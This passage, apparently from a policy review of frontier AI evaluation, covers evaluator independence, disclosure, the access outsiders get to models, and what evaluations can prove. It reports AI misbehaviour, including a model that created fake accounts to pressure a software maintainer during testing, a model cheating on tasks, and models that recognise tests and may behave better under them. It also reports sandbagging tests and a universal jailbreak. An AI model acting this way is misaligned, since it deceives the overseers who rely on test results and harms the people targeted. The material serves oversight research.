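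The same result also lets people keep the views they already held. If a model schemes after testers give it a goal and an opportunity, a worried reader concludes that it can scheme, while a sceptic concludes that it did what the testers told it to do. Leicht doubts that the two could agree on a threshold for cutting off the model's internet access.

Leicht argues that officials get used to doing nothing when evaluators publish a disturbing result and the model goes on sale anyway. If the danger was real, the evaluators should have called for the company to stop. If the result was only an early sign of where the technology was heading, the dramatic presentation was misleading, and opponents of regulation will bring it up when nothing bad happens. On this account, adding evaluators before there are rules for using their results could leave policy worse off. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under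 the radar?* (2024) raises a related problem: policy proposals at the time let companies choose which evaluations to run and did not ensure that the results led to action.

Events have since weakened Leicht's point about habit. When Leicht wrote, no government required a model to pass specific tests before release. In 2026 the British and American governments both responded to outside findings within days, so officials had not become desensitized to them. But the Fable 5 episode fits Leicht's account of rival interpretations fairly well, since the American government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the same bypass was.

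Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a recommendation, anywhere from no release to unrestricted release, and make clear whether the concern is about this model or the trend. The evaluators need not make the recommendation, but whoever does would need enough technical knowledge to weigh conflicting results. Leicht has identified a shortage of people who can interpret evidence, which governments could face even with more than enough people producing it.

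### An evaluator without power

When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No." A bank supervisor works for the government and can start proceedings that end in prison. METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it, and its staff know this, whereas a company cannot opt out of legally required oversight.

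Gyges nevertheless ranks lack of authority last among the objections. The first is that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's, socially and professionally, to audit the company under accountants' conflict-of-interest rules. The second is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, of whom Gyges thinks only a small fraction work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties. This critique only partly supports the view that capacity is not the constraint, because a staff shortage is a capacity problem that giving METR the legal power to enter Anthropic's offices would not solve.

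Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) answers some of this. It announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments, and it said evaluators should not hold equity in the company. These measures give METR no power over Anthropic. METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that even the AI Evaluator Forum's written standards for independence cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

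In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose what it found. Its position has improved slowly since then. Anthropic could still veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct in this case, but it is little evidence of what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a major release.

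An evaluator without authority can still influence policy, as Amazon's researchers did in June. Gyges's argument does establish that somebody must have the power to act, and that calling METR a supervisor could lead legislators to think somebody already has it.

### How much evidence to require before regulating

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if governments demand too much evidence before acting, they can prevent anyone from getting it. The paper responds to calls for "evidence-based" policy from, among others, California's governor, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani. The academics wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures.

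Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers study what they can easily measure, so a model's crude prejudices get more attention than its subtle ones. There is no data on disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. Tobacco and oil firms delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

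Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how it does its work, for instance by requiring it to register models, assess risks and report incidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

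They list fifteen process measures, including government institutes, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. Most of the benefit comes from documentation. Company lawyers commonly advise staff not to write down dangers, because a court may later see the document. If the law requires companies to record dangers and outsiders can examine the records, a company is better off dealing with the danger.

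The distinction is useful, but less sharp than the food example suggests. A duty to complete an outside assessment before release is a process rule, yet it works as a temporary ban if the few qualified assessors are busy. Casper and colleagues plausibly call the cost of registration practically negligible, but the same claim is less plausible for an assessment that takes weeks when models go out of date in months. A lack of research capacity would make this sensible law more burdensome.

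By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani, his sixteen original co-authors and three others now accepted that some people had used the language of evidence to justify inaction, and they too cited tobacco. They wanted policymakers to protect good-faith outside research and make large developers disclose more about safety. They also listed their ties to industry. Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article because five authors had not disclosed theirs.

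Two differences remain. Bommasani's group is wary of using the computing power or money spent on training to decide which developers face obligations, since both are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues agree that they are poor measures but think them good enough for process rules, where the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group also puts more weight on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to restrict a model, but measuring it requires expensive uplift studies, and Casper and colleagues warn that any forecast of it will be partly speculative. Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears, which would help with Leicht's complaint about results that lead to no action.

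Both sides want laws that help to create outside research, and neither thinks that research has to exist before the first law is passed. If they are right, the first thing lacking is legislation on disclosure and access, and a government that waits for independent researchers to make the case for it may wait a long time. The June order against Fable 5 was the opposite kind of measure, a substantive restriction based on thin evidence, and both sides would have reason to object to it.

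### Facts that divide the five views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who should bear the burden of proof, but most of it depends on seven questions of fact.

- How much do policymakers rely on developers' own evidence? Advocates of outside research say that they rely on it heavily and cannot check it. The Frontier Model Forum's position is easier to defend if that evidence usually holds up when somebody does check.
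- How much more do outsiders find with deep access? If ordinary customers can find most serious flaws, the money should go to many researchers. If they cannot, a few embedded evaluators or state inspectors may be worth more than hundreds of academics.
- Does control over access change what evaluators test and publish? Gyges and Bak-Coleman expect evaluators to soften their criticism of a company that can exclude them. Governments can apply similar pressure to their own institutes.
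- Does a lack of computing power keep academics from questions that matter to policy, or could they answer most of those questions with modest budgets?
- Does the source of an evaluator's money affect its findings? Social ties and job prospects might have the same effect, and in that case public funding alone would not make evaluators independent.
- Do contracts and the threat of legal action stop researchers from doing valuable work? Longpre and colleagues say yes. A safe harbor would achieve little if researchers mostly ignore the terms of service, or if companies hardly ever enforce them.
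- Do outside findings change what companies and governments do? Leicht and the ControlAI adviser saw little sign of it before 2026. If findings still seldom affect decisions, more access and money would produce better knowledge of frontier models and much the same policy.

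## How far policy rests on developers' own evidence

People who say that policy rests on developers' evidence may mean that developers produce most of what is known about frontier models, or that policymakers have no other evidence to use. Even if developers produce most of the evidence, officials could still get enough from other sources.

Several teams have counted who produces the evidence, but there seems to be no comparable count of what officials use. The best available test is therefore a case where the public record shows roughly what evidence officials had, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

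### Who runs the tests in a system card

The most direct count is in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper traced each evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers had internally carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations mapped.

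The cards cite about 353 evaluations by the developers themselves and 166 by outsiders, an average of nearly five and just over two per card. Outsiders therefore do a fair amount of the work that appears in these documents. But the same few organisations appear in several developers' cards, so the 166 outside evaluations represent far fewer than 166 separate opinions. If one of these organisations uses a flawed method, the flaw affects what the public learns about several companies.

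Some of these outside evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The researchers found that the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supported the rest. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if chance alone decided who funded whom. The researchers recommend more disclosure, a wider range of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parties.

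The method gives the same weight to an automated set of questions that runs overnight and to several weeks of red teaming by specialists, so the 68% figure could overstate or understate the developers' share of the serious work. The average of seven evaluations per card also looks low given how long the Fable 5 card is, probably because the map groups related tests together or includes many much shorter cards.

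A system card also omits tests that the developer ran but chose not to report, and anything that outsiders found after publication. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would not appear in the count, although it affected American policy in June more than any evaluation in the card did. The researchers acknowledge that undisclosed funding is also invisible.

### What readers of these documents cannot check

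Developers run most of the tests, which would matter less if readers could check the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of information that a company might disclose, with one point for each item disclosed in specific terms. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's scoring sheets, OpenAI got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how a site can block it. It got none for saying that it used "rigorous filtering" on its training data, because it did not describe the methods.

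Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and Google and Meta were not among them. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model and disclosing risks may expose them to lawsuits.

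Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. IBM said one of its models cost about $10 million to build, which is very little for this industry, so hardly any officials were worried about the model whose risk tests could be repeated. No company gave outsiders the means to repeat its safeguard tests or disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. Such overlap can inflate the scores.

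The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. Only seven companies filled in their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search public documents for the other six, including Anthropic. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped publishing figures they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

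The scores cover each company's main model as of May 2025, so they miss later improvements, including METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But the results on repeatable tests would have to improve a great deal before officials could rely on outside researchers to catch a developer's mistakes from published material alone.

Reports by outside evaluators also have gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Developers wrote 13 of them, and Apollo Research, METR and government institutes wrote the other seven. The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine items, such as the methods, the limitations and the evaluators' expertise. They did not judge the quality of the testing.

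Most reports explained what the evaluators had tested and how. Only seven of the 20 described the evaluators' resources, such as their depth of access, computing power or time. Three covered how the organisation had selected its evaluators, any conflicts of interest or the contracts involved. Those three mostly discussed the people hired to provide a human score for comparison. No report stated what would make its results out of date.

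These omissions make a reassuring result hard to interpret. If a report finds no dangerous ability, a reader needs to know whether the testers had a month with the full model or a few days with an ordinary account. The seven outside reports scored slightly better than the developers' reports, with an average of about 1.0 against 0.8. But all seven scored zero on the item that covers who selected and paid the evaluators, so a minister could not tell from them how independent their evidence was.

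Governments have seldom asked for this information. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 regulations, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on selection and payment, but only two did so for access and resources. Better reporting would cost much less than better access, although the researchers warn that it takes time from evaluators who already have little to spare.

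### Subjects that outsiders cover better

System cards for frontier models focus on dangers such as hacking and weapons. AI policy also covers bias, privacy and the environment, and on some of these subjects outsiders supply more detailed evidence than developers do.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers released alongside their models to evaluations published later. The first version of the study used 183 of these later sources, and the version presented in 2026 uses 248. Of the 248, 211 are entirely by outsiders and 17 entirely by developers. The other 20 are mixed, because a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

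The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A source got 0 for not mentioning a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

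Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. The gap was still present in all seven subjects after statistical adjustment for differences such as the year and the kind of organisation. Depending on the subject, the odds of getting a higher rather than a lower score were 9 to 106 times lower for developers' reports than for outside evaluations.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the two samples. They found most outside studies by searching for each subject by name and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a study of bias was included because it reported on bias. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores are good evidence that academic papers are a better place to start than a system card for learning about a model's biases, but they do little to show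 that outsiders do better work than developers when both study the same subject.

The comparison also leaves out joint work with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because these bodies mainly study other dangers. Outside researchers mostly study popular models, so a government whose citizens use a less popular model may find little outside research on it.

Developers now report less on some subjects. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest release. Reporting on environmental costs dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Ten interviews with people who work for commercial and nonprofit developers help explain why. One interviewee described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and said tests often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another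 thought companies kept quiet about environmental costs to avoid looking bad.

On some subjects, outside researchers cannot make up for what developers don't disclose. An outsider with an ordinary account can measure whether a model gives worse answers about one group of people than another, but nobody can find out by prompting a model where its training data came from, how much energy its training used, or what the company paid the workers who labelled the data. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports covered those workers at all, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them. A law requiring disclosure would change this, but more researchers or larger grants would not. This gap is the clearest support in these surveys for the view that legislation has to come before research capacity.

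The researchers who produced these surveys are not neutral. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman organised the 2024 open letter and helped to write the transparency index. Klyman also worked on the study of social impacts, as did Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Audit Cards* with Stephen Casper. Casper argues for laws that would require more disclosure. The researchers have published detailed scores, so anyone who suspects bias can score the same documents again.

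### What officials knew about Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Citing the model's skill at hacking, it limited access to selected partners, mainly large technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

At first, most of what anyone knew about the model came from Anthropic. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, those still unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. A legislator's aide who read this would have been relying secondhand on the company's announcement.

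The restriction kept out attackers, but also most people who could have checked the results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped, but did not doubt all the results.

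Outsiders could still argue about what the published figures meant. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's own account and concluded that Mythos was roughly what one should expect from a larger model, given the time that had passed. He still thought its hacking skills had become "quite scary" and that Project Glasswing was necessary. This sort of criticism doesn't require access to the model, but it has to take the developer's numbers as given.

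The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not have to rely on the developer's evidence, because it had access to the model, its own tests and years of results from earlier models for comparison. Besides the results that British ministers cited in a letter to business leaders, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure gave little reason to think that industrial systems were safe. AISI also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real network, which probably made the attacks easier.

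British ministers had this evidence within eight days of the announcement. American officials could read it too, and some of the advice they received used outside results. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited both Anthropic's internal assessments and independent evaluations when it urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

Companies in Project Glasswing supplied a third kind of evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud business reported that the model did better than earlier ones. These companies tried it on their own software, which neither Anthropic nor AISI could easily have done. But Anthropic had chosen the companies, and Amazon is one of its investors.

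By June the American government had some evidence of its own. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) reported on 24 June that, according to a US official, a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test. Officials may find this more persuasive than any benchmark score, but people without a security clearance cannot assess it. The report also does not show whether an older model would have found the same flaws.

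### How well Anthropic's account held up

On 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement and one day before the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a review of all the public evidence it could find. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", referring to both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) begins by separating the two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Finding a vulnerability involves, for instance, noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that crashes the program or lets an intruder run their own commands.

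Epoch agreed with the company on exploitation. It combined about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that yield a score) into one index and plotted the models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is therefore good, but how far ahead it was is uncertain.

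The review also explained why some people had thought the two models were about equal. They had compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to it, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Benchmarks hard enough to separate them came out only later, so even a well-informed official could not have settled the question from the public scores in April.

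Epoch was much less sure than Anthropic about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. No existing benchmark was still hard enough to measure this skill, so Epoch looked at real software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker support for Anthropic than it looks, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who spend far more money looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any decent tool.

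Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding security flaws. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Curl may not be typical, since it had been checked so heavily that few flaws may have been left to find. Still, it is the nearest thing in the review to a comparison in which older models searched the code first.

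Overall, Epoch judged that Mythos Preview's abilities were more than hype. It thought the model's main gain in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

If older models can find most of the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers will not stop them from finding flaws, though it should slow them down in turning those flaws into working attacks. In that case, companies outside Project Glasswing could also start searching their own code at once with models they already had. An official who had read only Anthropic's announcement might have missed both points.

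Epoch did this without special access, but it relied on people who had it. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index came from four tests, one created by AISI and another by Anthropic. For a third, ExploitBench, researchers can download full records of how other models performed, but can see only scores for the April version of Mythos Preview. For five of the 15 or so benchmarks and families of tests in the index, the results came mainly from publications by OpenAI, Anthropic or other developers. Epoch also has commercial ties. Its *support us* page lists work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, and for the EU's AI Office. Nothing in the review suggests that these ties affected it, and readers can check because it names the source of each number.

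### Whether policymakers had anything else

In the Mythos case, policymakers had evidence besides the developer's own. Britain had AISI's results almost immediately, and by late June the United States had results from its own classified systems. The American order of 12 June followed a finding by Amazon's researchers. Outsiders supplied some of the evidence behind the most important decisions of 2026, even though developers may produce two-thirds of the evaluations in system cards.

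Much of that outside evidence existed because a developer had allowed it. AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. If ministers had written another letter about that model on its release day, they would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word.

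A government that loses access to a model loses the chance to discover unexpected behaviour, as well as a second opinion on the developer's scores. During AISI's own tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, according to the institute's later investigation (AISI, 2026). The incident was a serious containment failure, but it also revealed behaviour that the institute had not set out to test.

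One well-documented episode cannot show what officials usually rely on. Mythos attracted far more attention than most models do, and Britain has the best-funded government institute. Reuel and colleagues state that policymakers and ordinary users rely on the results developers disclose, but they offer this as background and did not measure it. *Audit Cards* offers more direct evidence from interviews with ten experts, two of whom described policymakers as short of time and technical knowledge and inclined to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues concluded that other evaluators currently use these reports more than policymakers do. If so, the typical official may be relying on a summary, a briefing or a news story, and may not know who ran the tests it describes.

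Tracing citations would give a much better answer. Researchers could collect one year's AI bills, hearing transcripts, ministerial letters and official reports from a few countries and pick out every factual statement about what a model can do or how safe it is. They would then trace each statement back to whoever ran the test, because a bill that cites a think tank may be relying on a developer's system card. For each test, they would record whether the developer ran it, an outsider ran it with the developer's permission, or an outsider ran it without needing permission.

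They should also record what outside evidence was available on the day of the decision. Suppose most statements turn out to come from developers. If nobody else had tested the model by then, more research capacity would probably have helped. If outsiders had published relevant results that officials did not use, paying for more tests would do little, and the money might be better spent on staff who can read and explain the results. Leicht's complaint about a shortage of interpreters would then look stronger than the case for more evaluators.

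Researchers studying citations could easily classify the British letter, because it names AISI's tests, but they could not classify the undisclosed American order of 12 June from public documents. Officials may also cite a source other than the one that persuaded them, and lobbying and classified briefings leave few citations. Interviews with the people who drafted the decisions would fill some of these gaps, as would a rule requiring governments to publish the evidence for an emergency order once the emergency is over. A small university team could do the citation study now, because it needs no model access and almost no computing power.

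## What outsiders can find at each depth of model access

Outside testers' results depend on how much of the model they can see, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate aspects of access that cannot substitute for one another. For example, prompting alone is a poor way to find a hidden trigger, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset.

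### Three levels of access

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of complying with the AI Act. The Code commits signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not define the term, but it lists three standards that could qualify: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" techniques. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluations, existing standards and research on open-weight models, and matched each standard to a level of access. In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples.

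| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read outputs and written reasoning, try earlier versions and versions without safety training, switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
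| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word and the filters' scores | Also tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change all internal signals, retrain the model towards a goal of the tester's choosing, examine the filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

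AL1 gives a tester much more access than an ordinary customer has, including to a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. This helps to show whether the model lacks the ability to do a dangerous task or only refuses to do it. With AL1 access, a skilled team can find serious problems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

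Most of the errors that remain at AL1 are missed dangers. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as a certain phrase, that make a model misbehave.

Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take humans that long at a set success rate. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's staff reviewed the runs and discounted successes the model had achieved by cheating. The staff had to read the records of the runs to make this correction, but they didn't need deeper access to the model.

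AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one. A researcher who sees only the chosen tokens may need thousands of runs to discover that the model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, while one who also sees the probabilities may need only one run. This works when one or two tokens, such as "yes" or "no", distinguish good behaviour from bad. It helps much less with an agent that goes wrong after hundreds of steps.

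Fine-tuning helps testers find abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, since a little extra training can bring them back. Testers then have to check that they have uncovered an existing ability and not taught the model a new one. The AL2 package also leaves out the model's internal signals, so testers still can't tell whether a well-behaved model has recognised the test without saying so.

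At AL3, outside researchers can look for this directly. They can also calculate which small changes to the model's internal state would produce harmful behaviour, which is far more efficient than guessing at prompts. The remaining errors are mostly ones of interpretation. For example, an internal signal that seems to mean "deception" might also appear when the model reads a spy novel. The developer may also change the model between the test and the release, which can undermine the result at any level of access.

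In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods, which read or alter a model's internals, on a closed model. The evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models, where testers used them to find harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Anyone can practise on open-weight models without permission, but the methods' advantage over prompting may be larger or smaller on a more capable model with different safeguards.

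The information in the table matters because some dangers lie outside the model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a gap in the company's use of its bioweapon filters, which lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the public product would not have revealed the gap.

Time may be the scarcest of the three. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. An evaluation that short falls below AL1, however much of the model the testers can see. In a week, testers can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. Keeping to the 20 days would be a smaller change and would improve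 almost every kind of test.

### Access levels and assurance levels

A tester's access to a model only partly determines how much others can trust an audit of its developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly vouch only for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 covers risks across the whole company and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

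An evaluation can rank high on the access scale and produce excellent technical findings, yet provide low assurance about the company. For example, an evaluator with AL3 access might inspect every internal signal of a model but have only the company's word that its own staff use the same model. Legislators who want to know what a company does with its unreleased models would have to ask for interviews, logs and governance records as well as model access.

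### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 tries, and each try is independent. Each try has a 0.999 chance of looking fine, so the chance that 1,000 tries all look fine is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A tester who runs 1,000 tries therefore has a 63% chance of seeing the problem, and one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to a clean result. If a tester sees no failures in *n* tries, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. So 300 clean tries rule out a failure rate much above 1%, and it takes 3,000 to rule out one much above 0.1%.

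A tester can put 3,000 short questions to a chatbot in an afternoon if the developer's query limits allow it. Testing agents takes longer. Suppose each run takes eight hours and the tester may have 20 going at once, day and night. That makes 60 runs a day, or 420 a week, which would give only a 34% chance of revealing the one-in-1,000 problem. Twenty business days, or four calendar weeks, would allow 1,680 runs and raise the chance to 81%.

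Real agent tests are often much smaller than that. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated corporate attack. If the model had failed all ten, AISI could have ruled out only true success rates above about 26%.

Whether one failure in 1,000 matters depends on how often people use the model. At that rate, a developer whose internal agents carry out a million tasks would have about 1,000 failures. For problems this rare, reading the developer's records may be more useful than running new tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew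 about. Outside evaluators could not generate that many transcripts themselves, but they could search them with the right permission.

### When the model recognises the test

More samples reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In that case, 3,000 clean runs are good evidence of how the model behaves in tests but very little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

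Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, shows what a tester gains by seeing more than the model's answers. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid some consequence. It created a situation in which high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100% on the different versions of the test, so someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to worry.

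But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples, it found at least moderate signs that GPT-5.5 recognised that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% in a comparison condition. The written reasoning can't show whether the model was honest for good reasons or because it expected someone to check.

To answer it, researchers have to change the model's assessment of its situation and run the test again. In the o3 experiment, they edited the model's written reasoning. A white-box version changes the model's internal activity instead. For example, researchers can show the model pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and record how its internal activity differs. They then suppress that difference while the model does the task.

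According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed signals of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain forms of misbehaviour. This suggests that ordinary tests had made both models look slightly better than they were. Suppressing a signal can also disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with tests, so the experiment is most convincing when researchers also suppress an unrelated signal and compare the results.

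Apollo's case for white-box access, published in May 2026, is largely about what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal, and may also make models better at concealing their reasoning. Internal signals are harder to suppress. Besides the unspoken test awareness found in Mythos Preview, Apollo cites a newer Anthropic method that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. These explanations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it. An evaluator using such a method would need to know how often it raises false alarms.

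Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have at least a model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and the internal signals it produces as it composes an answer. If a developer has built a way to suppress test awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. These requests draw on all three levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, but leave out some of AL3, such as retraining the model towards a goal of the tester's choosing. Apollo would use this access itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, sharing a control that a developer's staff already use seems an easy way to deal with a known distortion, and the model never has to leave the company.

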